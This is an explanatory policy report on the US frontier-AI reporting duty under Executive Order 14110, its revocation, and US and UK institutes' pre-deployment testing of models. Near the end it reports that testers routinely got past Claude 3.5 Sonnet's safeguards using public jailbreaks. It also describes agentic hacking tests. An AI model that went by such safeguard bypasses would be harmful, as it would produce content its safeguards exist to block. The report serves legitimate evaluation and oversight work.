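# Frontier AI testing and government access after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

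## The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build the largest artificial intelligence models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network on their own. Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make certain developers report their activities, security measures and test results to the United States government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did not sign another order on the most capable models, Executive Order 14409, until June 2026.

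A company can let outsiders see its safety testing in several ways, which people often confuse. It can report its own results to the government, give government evaluators access to a model so they can run their own tests, or publish its findings. Section 4.2(a) covered only reporting to the government, so its revocation did not automatically change access or publication.

A red-team test is a structured attempt to find dangerous abilities or flaws in an AI system by acting as an adversary. The name comes from American Cold War simulations in which the "red team" played the enemy (Insurance Journal, 2024). Pre-deployment evaluation is any testing of a model before its public release, by the developer or by outsiders. It includes red-team tests and simpler measurements, such as a model's score on a virology exam. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer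 publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Companies made promises about testing before any order required a report. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, pledged at the White House to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, and report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) counts 15 companies by the end of 2023, with Apple joining in July 2024, and presents the executive order as built on those pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would test for them. No law penalized companies for breaking either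 set of promises, but both sets remained in place after the order was revoked, so a company that continued testing in 2025 may have done so to keep its promises.

### What section 4.2(a) required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models", so a company could owe a report before it had trained anything. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation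 of software weaknesses; and evading human control through deception. A model that met this definition was covered even if it had safeguards.

The order lists four kinds of information.

1. Training: any ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce such a model, including the physical and digital protections around the training process.
2. Weights: who owns and holds the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief would need to run a copy), and how the company protects them.
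3. Test results: how the model performed in red-team tests, with a description of what the company had done to meet safety objectives.
4. Computing clusters: the existence, location and total computing power of any very large cluster. This item applied to individuals and other organizations as well as companies.

When Commerce later drafted a rule to carry out the order, it added a catch-all for "other information" about safety, reliability or national security, and listed it among the things section 4.2(a) mandated, although the order contains no such item.

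When people speak of mandatory safety testing under the order, they usually mean its requirement to report test results. The order tied these reports to testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency, had yet to write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This wording did not require companies to run tests. On a plain reading, a company that had run no biological test had no biological result to report. The eventual guidance might have become a de facto list of required tests, but the order was revoked before that became clear.

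Section 4.2(a) required companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis", but it did not require them to do so before releasing a model. Press accounts tended to make the duty sound stronger. GRIP's *AI and cloud computing firms to be required to file cyber protection reports*, for instance, describes the order as requiring developers to share safety-test results before public release. The section also did not require companies to bring in outside testers or let government staff use a model. Government testers instead got access through voluntary agreements that two developers signed with Commerce's testing body in August 2024.

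In its notice of the proposed rule, Commerce said it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential (Federal Register, 2024). The underlying statute forbids the government to disclose such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. A company could therefore have complied fully and sent Commerce all its red-team results without telling the public anything.

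### Where the power came from

Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, because an executive order cannot by itself create a power to demand documents from private companies. Congress passed the Act in 1950 for the Korean War and has renewed it, in whole or in part, dozens of times. It is best known for letting the president give military contracts priority, but section 705 also authorizes the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. This authority expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated it to Commerce, which in turn delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs export controls. The bureau had long used it to survey defense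 suppliers, and the proposed AI rule would have amended the existing survey regulations, as Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) notes.

Commerce had to justify extending a survey of defense suppliers to the red-team results of a chatbot. It said that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and will need the most capable ones to compete with foreign rivals. In its view, the government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build such models, in case it has to stimulate supply. The government also needs to know whether the models behave reliably, because an unpredictable one can cause accidents in military use, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. Commerce added that the government must prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use similar models to make weapons.

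The steps about supply and reliability fit easily within a law about industrial capacity. The last step is harder to fit, because a finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen reveals little about whether a factory can deliver. Commerce connected the two by arguing that the results would show whether the defense industry needed new investment or better safeguards. Most safety advocates wanted the reports for findings of this kind, the purpose furthest from what the Act is ordinarily for.

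### The threshold, and which models crossed it

A definition based on dangerous abilities is awkward to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order set interim thresholds for Commerce to replace. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, such as additions and multiplications, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The duty also covered any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training and whose machines were in one data center, connected by very fast links.

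A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model that reached the model threshold. Real training runs get perhaps 40 percent of the maximum, so training would take about 29 days. The order therefore covered any cluster that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month.

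By a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). Two of these are for making a prediction, and four are for working out and applying the correction. The training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold, so the model would not have triggered a report. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek built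 its R1 model on V3 and released it on 20 January 2025, the day of the revocation. R1 alarmed many people in Washington, but it would have been too small to trigger a report, and in any case Commerce's rule was to cover only US persons.

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is by contrast above the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations. xAI has not published a parameter count, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. The company trained the model in Memphis on a cluster that began with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format then usual for training, so the cluster's maximum was about 10^20 operations per second, almost exactly the order's threshold for computing clusters. If it ran for three months at 40 percent of that maximum, it performed about 3 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks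 the size of training runs, has estimated between 4 and 5 × 10^26.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also from February 2025, probably crossed the order's reporting threshold, but nobody outside the company can show that it did. OpenAI called the model its largest to date without disclosing its size or training compute.

Even a company that knew how much computation it had used had some room in how to count the operations. Chips typically multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which Commerce proposed to count as two operations. If a developer counted each step as one operation instead, a model at 1.5 × 10^26 operations under the Commerce method would come to 0.75 × 10^26, below the reporting threshold. In its comments on the rule, the software trade association SIIA (2024) noted that several counting methods were in use and asked the bureau to adopt principles that members of the Frontier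 Model Forum, a body set up by the leading developers, had agreed on.

These examples suggest that the order was revoked just as red-team results for a finished model above the threshold, the most valuable information section 4.2(a) could have produced, were coming due. The large models released in 2024 for which there are good figures fell short of the threshold, and the first model that clearly passed it appeared about a month after the revocation. The duty also covered planned training, so xAI and perhaps OpenAI should have had plans to report during 2024.

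### How far the duty was in force

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports, and Commerce used a survey to do so. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced the plan at a Stanford event. The bureau sent the survey out on 26 January, the same day the law firm Akin Gump published its summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 29 January, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, as Norman-Diamond (2024) wrote for Fox News.

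The Bureau of Industry and Security sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, and these companies were required to answer. The bureau's press release for the later rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), refers to the survey as a "pilot survey".

At least some companies reported, but very little is public about which ones. The best evidence is one sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), which says that developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. Commerce did not name the companies, say how many there were or disclose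 which models the results concerned. If nearly every finished model was below the threshold, as the department had written a month earlier, then the companies must have reported on smaller models or on ones still in development. Some firms may also have reported tests while others reported only plans. The confidentiality rules make it hard to learn more.

The survey collected information only once, but on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have required regular reporting. Each quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new computing cluster above the reporting threshold, that was under way or planned within the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any follow-up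 questions. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop notifying the bureau. The proposal kept the threshold for models but raised the minimum speed of the links between machines in the cluster threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

Commerce estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and clusters. It wrote that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing a list Epoch AI had compiled that April. The lower bound of zero is a little odd, because the bureau had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier and should have known whether any of them owned a reportable cluster. Perhaps it chose a range wide enough to avoid revealing anything companies had told it in confidence.

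Industry objected mainly to the workload. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, called quarterly reporting too heavy a burden and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Commerce had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is a small burden for firms that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. CCIA's doubt that the bureau could review so much material so quickly is more convincing. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a law firm note written after comments closed on 11 October, said that a company that ignored the rule would risk civil and criminal penalties. It reported only 50 comments and predicted a final rule within months.

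Commerce did not issue a final rule before the change of government, so the quarterly notices never became binding. If the proposed rule had been in force, companies would have had to submit a notice on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, covering any training above the threshold planned up to mid-July. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal or took no further action on it.

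In practice, then, the reporting duty amounted to one compulsory survey, some number of confidential answers to it, and a draft.

### The revocation and the power that survived it

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of other Biden-era orders. The revocation removed the instruction to Commerce but left open what should happen to the actions agencies had already taken under Executive Order 14110. Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, directed the President's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order and identify any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The survey and the proposed rule were both subject to that review.

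Neither order changed the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can amend or repeal. Commerce's proposed rule had cited as its authority the Act, the older delegation in Executive Order 13603, and Executive Order 14110. The first two were still in force on 21 January 2025. By Commerce's own account of its powers, it could seemingly have sent AI developers another survey that week if the new administration had wanted one. The bureau was still using surveys in November 2026, when it and the Department of War announced one of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, as Newsroom America reported.

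The statutory power later lapsed for unrelated reasons. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a gap in October and November 2025, the second in forty years. It also lists the few provisions that never expire. The information power in section 705 is not among them, so the government could not have used it to demand reports during the gap. This did not affect AI developers, because the order that applied the power to them had been revoked more than eight months earlier.

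Congress has since renewed the Act for short periods. A four-month extension in November 2025 ran to 30 January 2026, and the annual defense bill then extended the Act to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law next moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the law was signed at the beginning of September. A House bill would renew the Act for five years, to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the bill left committee in April 2026 on a vote of 41 to 0 but had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

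## What the revocation can and cannot test

In 2024 the leading American developers tested their models while the reporting duty was in force. They had also made public pledges, they had customers to reassure, and some of them worried about what they were building. Nobody could tell from the tests alone which of these reasons mattered. The revocation removed the reporting duty but left the other reasons in place. It may therefore serve as a natural experiment, in which researchers use a change they didn't control to estimate the effect of what changed.

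The method works best when the change is unrelated to the behavior under study, and the revocation mostly meets that condition. President Trump did not revoke the order because companies were testing too much or too little. His list of revocations in the Federal Register opens with a Biden order on racial equity and gives the general aim as restoring common sense to government. The note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* places the AI order at item (ggg), the 59th on the list. The companies had some involvement, since trade associations had complained about the proposed rule and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was advising the new President. But neither fact had much to do with how much testing any company was doing that January.

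### The treatment and the four outcomes

The treatment, meaning the change whose effects are being studied, is the loss of the reporting duty on 20 January 2025. Platformer's spring 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* overstates this change, describing the Biden order as instructing companies to perform safety tests and its replacement as having "effectively ended safety testing requirements". Anyone who accepts that description will take each test after January 2025 as proof that companies test without compulsion, although the order had not compelled them to test before then either.

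Four outcomes could have changed: private reporting to the government, evaluator access, publication, and the time and effort companies spend on testing.

Anyone can observe publication. A system card has a date, and a reader can compare it with the company's previous one. Outsiders learn of evaluator access only when a company or a testing body mentions it, so silence could mean that no test took place or that nobody announced it. Time and effort are even harder to observe, because the public learns how many people spent how many days testing a model only if the company volunteers a figure or an employee talks to a journalist. Private reports leave no public trace unless the sender or the recipient mentions them.

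This is an awkward mismatch. The duty covered private reports, which outsiders cannot see, and did not cover publication, which they can.

### Six reasons to test

The table lists six reasons a company might test its models and share the results and, for each, what to expect after the revocation if it were the main reason.

| Explanation | What to expect after January 2025 | What an outsider could look for |
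|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Reports to Commerce stop. Tests on the order's four subjects may shrink. Access and publication change little. | Thinner biological and cyber tests in system cards soon after the revocation |
| Expectation of future law | Testing continues while a state, Congress or the European Union seems likely to legislate, and weakens when bills fail. | Changes that follow the fortunes of bills |
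| Wish for the government's goodwill or contracts | Companies do what the administration of the day wants. | Less access while officials disparage safety work, more once they ask for it |
| Use of the government's classified expertise | Access continues for subjects such as nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, where officials know things that companies cannot. | Joint tests on those subjects and few others |
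| Customers and reputation | Publication continues, because customers can see it. Unseen work is the first to go. | Fuller system cards from companies that sell to businesses, and improvements after bad press |
| The company's own concern about risk | Testing grows as models become more capable, including tests that nobody outside will see. | A company delaying or restricting a release because of a result |

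A company will usually have several of these motives at once, and some are hard to tell apart. A company worried about a future law and one worried about what its own model might do may both hire more testers. Motives are easiest to distinguish when acting on them requires a sacrifice. For example, a company that postpones a profitable release over a test result nobody else knew about is probably not doing it to protect its reputation.

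### Comparing changes across companies

A simple comparison of testing before and after January 2025 would mix the effect of the revocation with the effects of everything else that happened in those months. The standard remedy, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

One possible measure is the share of flagship releases for which a company or agency reported a US government test. A flagship release is a company's public release of a model it presents as its most capable at that date. The figures below are invented.

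| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with an access agreement | 8 of 10 releases (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | −20 points |
| Companies without one | 3 of 10 releases (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | −10 points |

The share fell by 20 points at the companies with agreements and by 10 points at the other companies, perhaps because everyone was rushing to release. Subtracting that common change gives a difference-in-differences estimate of the revocation's effect, −20 − (−10) = −10 points. The estimate depends on the assumption that the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the revocation.

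The real companies all lost the reporting duty on the same day, so the ten points would measure how differently companies with agreements reacted from the rest, not the effect of losing the duty. Companies with agreements might have reacted differently because they already had working relations with the government's testers.

Another limit is that a company with no agreement in 2024 probably had no US government test to report, which would put its share at zero, with no room to fall. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) met a similar problem in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, when they studied British companies that had to start issuing quarterly reports. They could not use difference-in-differences to study the content of those reports because those companies had issued none before.

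Comparing different tests within each company looks more promising. If a company cut back its tests on the order's four subjects, such as biological weapons, in early 2025 but kept up its tests for, say, hateful output, that would be fairly good evidence that the order had mattered. System cards are detailed enough to check this. Foreign developers, which Commerce's rule would not have covered, are another possible comparison group, but DeepSeek differs from OpenAI in so many ways that it would be risky to assume their testing would have followed the same trend if the order had stayed in place.

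### What could distort the answer

Commerce barely enforced the duty beyond its one survey, and there is no public record of a penalty. Removing such a light duty should change little even if stronger ones have large effects, so the revocation is a poor test of what stronger duties do.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to measuring the revocation's effect. The public can't compare what companies sent Commerce in 2024 with what they may have kept sending voluntarily in 2025, so it couldn't tell whether reporting had stopped completely or continued in full. Researchers have to rely instead on evidence about government access to models and on published test results, which the revocation could affect only indirectly. For example, a company that no longer had to prepare results for Commerce might drop a test altogether, and the test would then be missing from its system card too.

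Companies also expected the repeal. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and it was close to certain after the election on 5 November. A company could have cut back on testing in December, in which case the pre-revocation figures would already include part of the effect and the change in January would understate it. Comparing the periods before and after the election instead would fix this, but it would leave only about ten weeks of baseline data on evaluator access, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed their access agreements in late August 2024.

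The test is also limited by the number of companies, since only about six American companies build models at this level. Suppose that two had agreements and four did not, and that the two with agreements reduced their testing the most. There are 15 ways to pick two companies from six, so chance alone would produce that result one time in 15, or 6.7 percent. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent, so even the most lopsided result possible would miss the usual standard. Counting releases instead of companies gives larger numbers but does not really help, because the same management decides how to test all of a company's models.

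Models meanwhile grew more capable, which gave companies more to test and more reason to worry about risks. If rising capability increased testing by as much as losing the duty reduced it, the record would show no change. Faster competition could have reduced testing by leaving less time for it before each release. Both trends were independent of the order and continued throughout 2025 and 2026.

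The revocation was the main legal change for only about six months. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. Even before August, companies knew that the European duties were coming. Official attitudes also changed around the time of the revocation. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer. A company that published less that spring may have been responding to the new attitude in Washington rather than to the loss of the duty.

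### Reading continuity and reading retreat

These problems weaken some possible findings more than others. If a company kept publishing and admitting evaluators after January 2025, the reporting duty was not necessary to keep that company doing so. The small number of companies hardly matters here, because the finding about each company depends only on what that company did.

Continued publication, however, would not show whether private reports to Commerce stopped. Nor would it show whether a law requiring tests, with penalties, would produce more or better ones, since the order had no such mandate. And a company that expects a law within two years has good reason to keep its testing team together, so legal pressure could influence testing even with no law in force.

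Lennox and Pittman's *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* examines a British reform that let private companies that had been required to pay for an audit go without one. After the reform, outsiders could infer that a company that kept paying for an audit wanted one, which they could not infer while audits were mandatory. AI developers had no duty to invite government testers either before or after January 2025, so a developer's choice to do so was informative throughout. Only continued private reporting to Commerce would have become informative in this way after the repeal, and outsiders cannot see those reports.

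A cutback is harder to interpret because it could have many causes. A late system card from one company in 2026 might reflect a hurried launch, the departure of a few key staff, or a decision to copy a rival that had published late without consequences. To blame the revocation with any confidence, we would need evidence that several companies cut back on the subjects the order covered within a few months of it, with no similar cuts elsewhere.

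Platformer reported that in May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models. The reporting duty had not been restored, so this rise in access cannot be an effect of it. The rise fits better with a desire for goodwill, an interest in government expertise, or alarm at what the models could do.

### How companies responded when other disclosure duties ended

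Researchers have measured what happened after other governments dropped disclosure duties that covered hundreds of companies. From 2007, companies listed in Britain had to publish a short trading statement in each half of the year, in addition to their half-yearly and annual reports, which in practice meant reporting quarterly. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, removed the requirement on 7 November 2014.

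*Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, a study by Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal for the CFA Institute Research Foundation, followed 471 companies to the end of 2015. Only 45, or 9.6 percent, stopped reporting quarterly. These companies were relatively small, energy companies were the most common among them, and none had been giving investors sales or earnings forecasts. Only nine of the 45 had reported quarterly by choice before 2007.

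The study counts 224 voluntary reporters in 2007, so by a rough calculation the law had brought at least 247 of the 471 companies into quarterly reporting. Of those, 36 stopped once they could, which is at most about 15 percent.

Pozen and colleagues suggest several reasons why so few companies stopped quarterly reporting. Companies already had a routine for it, and the rules let them write a few paragraphs instead of full accounts. Executives may have feared that investors would read stopping as bad news. Some companies also had American competitors or an American listing, and American rules require quarterly reports. Pressure from fund managers is a less likely reason. Companies were still producing quarterly reports in December 2016, when the fund managers' trade body, the Investment Association, urged them to stop, according to IAS Plus' *Investment Association calls on companies to cease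 quarterly reporting* (2016).

The British data also show why a comparison group matters. Between 2007 and 2009, the average number of analysts following a company rose more at companies that had reported quarterly by choice all along (from 3.77 to 4.78) than at companies new to quarterly reporting (from 2.79 to 3.39). Without the first group, the rise at the second would look like a benefit of the new duty.

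Counting who stopped can miss changes in what companies disclose. The British duty allowed statements without figures, and Nallareddy and colleagues found that the share of voluntary reporters giving both sales and earnings fell from 52 percent in 2005 to 19 percent in 2010. They think some companies may have taken the regulator's low minimum to mean they could disclose less. System cards could lose detail in the same way while still appearing with every release, and checking only that they exist would miss the change.

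The British case is a reasonably good comparison for publication by AI developers. Investors notice when a quarterly statement disappears, and customers and journalists notice when a system card does. If each of six AI companies had the same 9.6 percent chance of stopping, there would be about a 55 percent chance that none of them stopped. It would therefore be unsurprising if all six continued, even if the duty had made a minority of companies comply. The comparison is poor for private reports to Commerce. AI companies had answered one survey, while British firms had seven years of routine, and ending a confidential report sends no bad signal to anyone, so more of the AI companies would probably stop.

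The American conflict minerals rule is closer to a duty that the government stops enforcing. Under a 2010 law, listed companies must check whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups profit from mining. They file a short form each year and, if the minerals may have come from the region, a longer report on how they checked their suppliers. On 7 April 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that filed only the short form. That relief was still in effect in 2026, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*.

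Very few companies used the relief at first. The law firm Cooley, summarizing a count of the 2017 filings, reports that only 125 companies that had filed the longer report the year before dropped it. Of these, 95 filed nothing and 30 filed only the short form. Overall, 911 companies filed both documents in 2017 and 241 filed only the short form. But the relief came less than eight weeks before the filing deadline, when companies had presumably done most of the work, so later years are a better test.

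The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has counted the filings each year. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) reports that the number of companies filing anything fell 18 percent, from 1,230 in 2016 to 1,005 in 2022. The number had already been falling by about 46 a year between 2014 and 2016, before enforcement was relaxed. It fell by 65 in 2017, the largest drop of any year, and then by an average of 32 a year until 2022. A later GAO report counts 1,017 filers in 2023. Some industry representatives told GAO that companies had stopped filing because they no longer feared punishment, while regulators pointed to mergers and to companies leaving the stock market. The trend gives little evidence that the 2017 announcement had a large effect, though it cannot rule out a small one.

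Among the companies that still filed, an estimated 78 percent reported checking their supply chains in 2020 and 94 percent in 2023. These figures may slightly overstate how well the rule held up, because companies that stopped filing aren't counted. Independent audits of the checks fell from 19 in 2016 to 16 in 2017, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2018), and to seven by 2023. A company needs an audit only if it calls its products conflict-free, so the numbers were always small and the 2017 relief may have had little to do with the decline. Still, audits are the part of the system most like outside testing of an AI model, and they held up less well than the companies' own reporting.

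The minerals duty remained law, and the regulator could start enforcing it again, so some companies may have kept filing out of caution. AI developers had no such duty after January 2025, though Commerce could still have sent another survey. The minerals filings are also public. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik et al., 2024) found that companies sourced minerals more responsibly when the public paid more attention to these disclosures, and one industry representative told GAO that companies keep reporting for fear of losing business. Both observations support the customers-and-reputation explanation for system cards, but they don't apply to confidential red-team results, which customers never see.

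## The US government's testing body before and after January 2025

The Commerce Department created its testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 29 August 2024, the institute announced voluntary access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agreement set terms for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two sides would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute.

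Both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. California's legislature was about to vote on a broad AI bill at the time (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, 2024), so both companies had a reason to look cooperative. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, but both companies still gave the institute a model to test that autumn.

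### Why the agreements outlived the order

Revoking Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 did not cancel the agreements, because they rested on the companies' consent and not on section 4.2(a) of the order. NIST had presented the tests as building on the order and on the companies' earlier pledges, but either side could withdraw before the revocation and still could afterwards.

The institute also had the backing of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25 and dated 24 October, which made it the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The memorandum directed Commerce to build a lasting capacity to run unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and system autonomy. It assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department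 and directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of hacking ability.

NSM-25 also set deadlines for the institute. It had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to seek tests of at least two unreleased frontier models, if companies cooperated. It had 270 days to send the President a summary of its findings, and had to send another at least once a year after that. It is unclear whether the institute ever sent one.

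President Trump's revocation order left NSM-25 in place. The memorandum described itself as carrying out section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, so it presumably fell under the review of Biden-era AI actions that he ordered three days later. It nevertheless remained in force until 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 does not mention the testing body.

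The agreements and the memorandum were both still in place, so any collapse in access in early 2025 would more likely have come from staff losses or a change in official attitudes than from the revocation.

### How a joint test ran in late 2024

In the months before the revocation, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Before each release, they had access to the model for a limited period and gave the company their findings. They published a short overview and a long technical report on each model, four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

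US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the testing procedure in their technical report on Sonnet. Staff first ran draft tests on a set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that could make the model seem less capable than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment, ran the full set, and reviewed the results, fixing a few remaining bugs.

Many tests ran the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model replied with reasoning and a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the output. This cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

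The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. Each model got ten attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it, because a real user who can check the result can also keep trying. The American institute used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 that experts had written privately, partly to make the answers less likely to be in the models' training data. The British institute graded its challenges by difficulty, and its "apprentice" level corresponds to someone with one to three years of professional experience. When Sonnet failed certain tasks, the British testers gave it hints or corrected its approach to see how much human help it needed.

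For biology, the American institute gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared its answers with those of PhD-level experts. Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on data tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings for either model.

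The table gives the main scores. Each comparison figure is the best result among the other models in that test. Those models included earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking challenges | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
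| US: improving other machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these gaps are very small. Sonnet solved 13 of the American challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. On the 14 British challenges at apprentice level, Sonnet solved five and the best comparison model four. But o1 solved 18 of the American challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved. Its average success rate fell to 35 percent when it had only one attempt per challenge.

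The testing setup affected the scores too. The institutes had tuned their agent software to work well with the two Sonnet models, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The early version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools, which the testers had to work around. Because the institutes published their work, outsiders can see that the reported o1 results differ. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives its apprentice-level score as 36 percent, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46 percent, the figure in the table.

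Unlike the o1 test, the Sonnet test covered a fourth subject, safeguards, which is how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. The American testers got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model answer what it should refuse). The British testers also routinely got past them. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes these results as consistent with earlier research on other systems.

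Neither institute ruled on whether a model was safe to release, and both technical reports warn readers not to draw that conclusion. The overviews don't mention any changes Anthropic or OpenAI made in response to the findings.

The institute was also building links to agencies with classified knowledge. Hacking specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of o1's attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. On 20 November 2024 the institute launched the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brought those bodies together with the Defense and Energy departments (Department of Energy, 2024). Ten national laboratories also joined, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

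But the American scores in the table come from public benchmarks that Anthropic and OpenAI could have run themselves. If officials told the companies anything they could not have learned on their own, the published reports do not include it.
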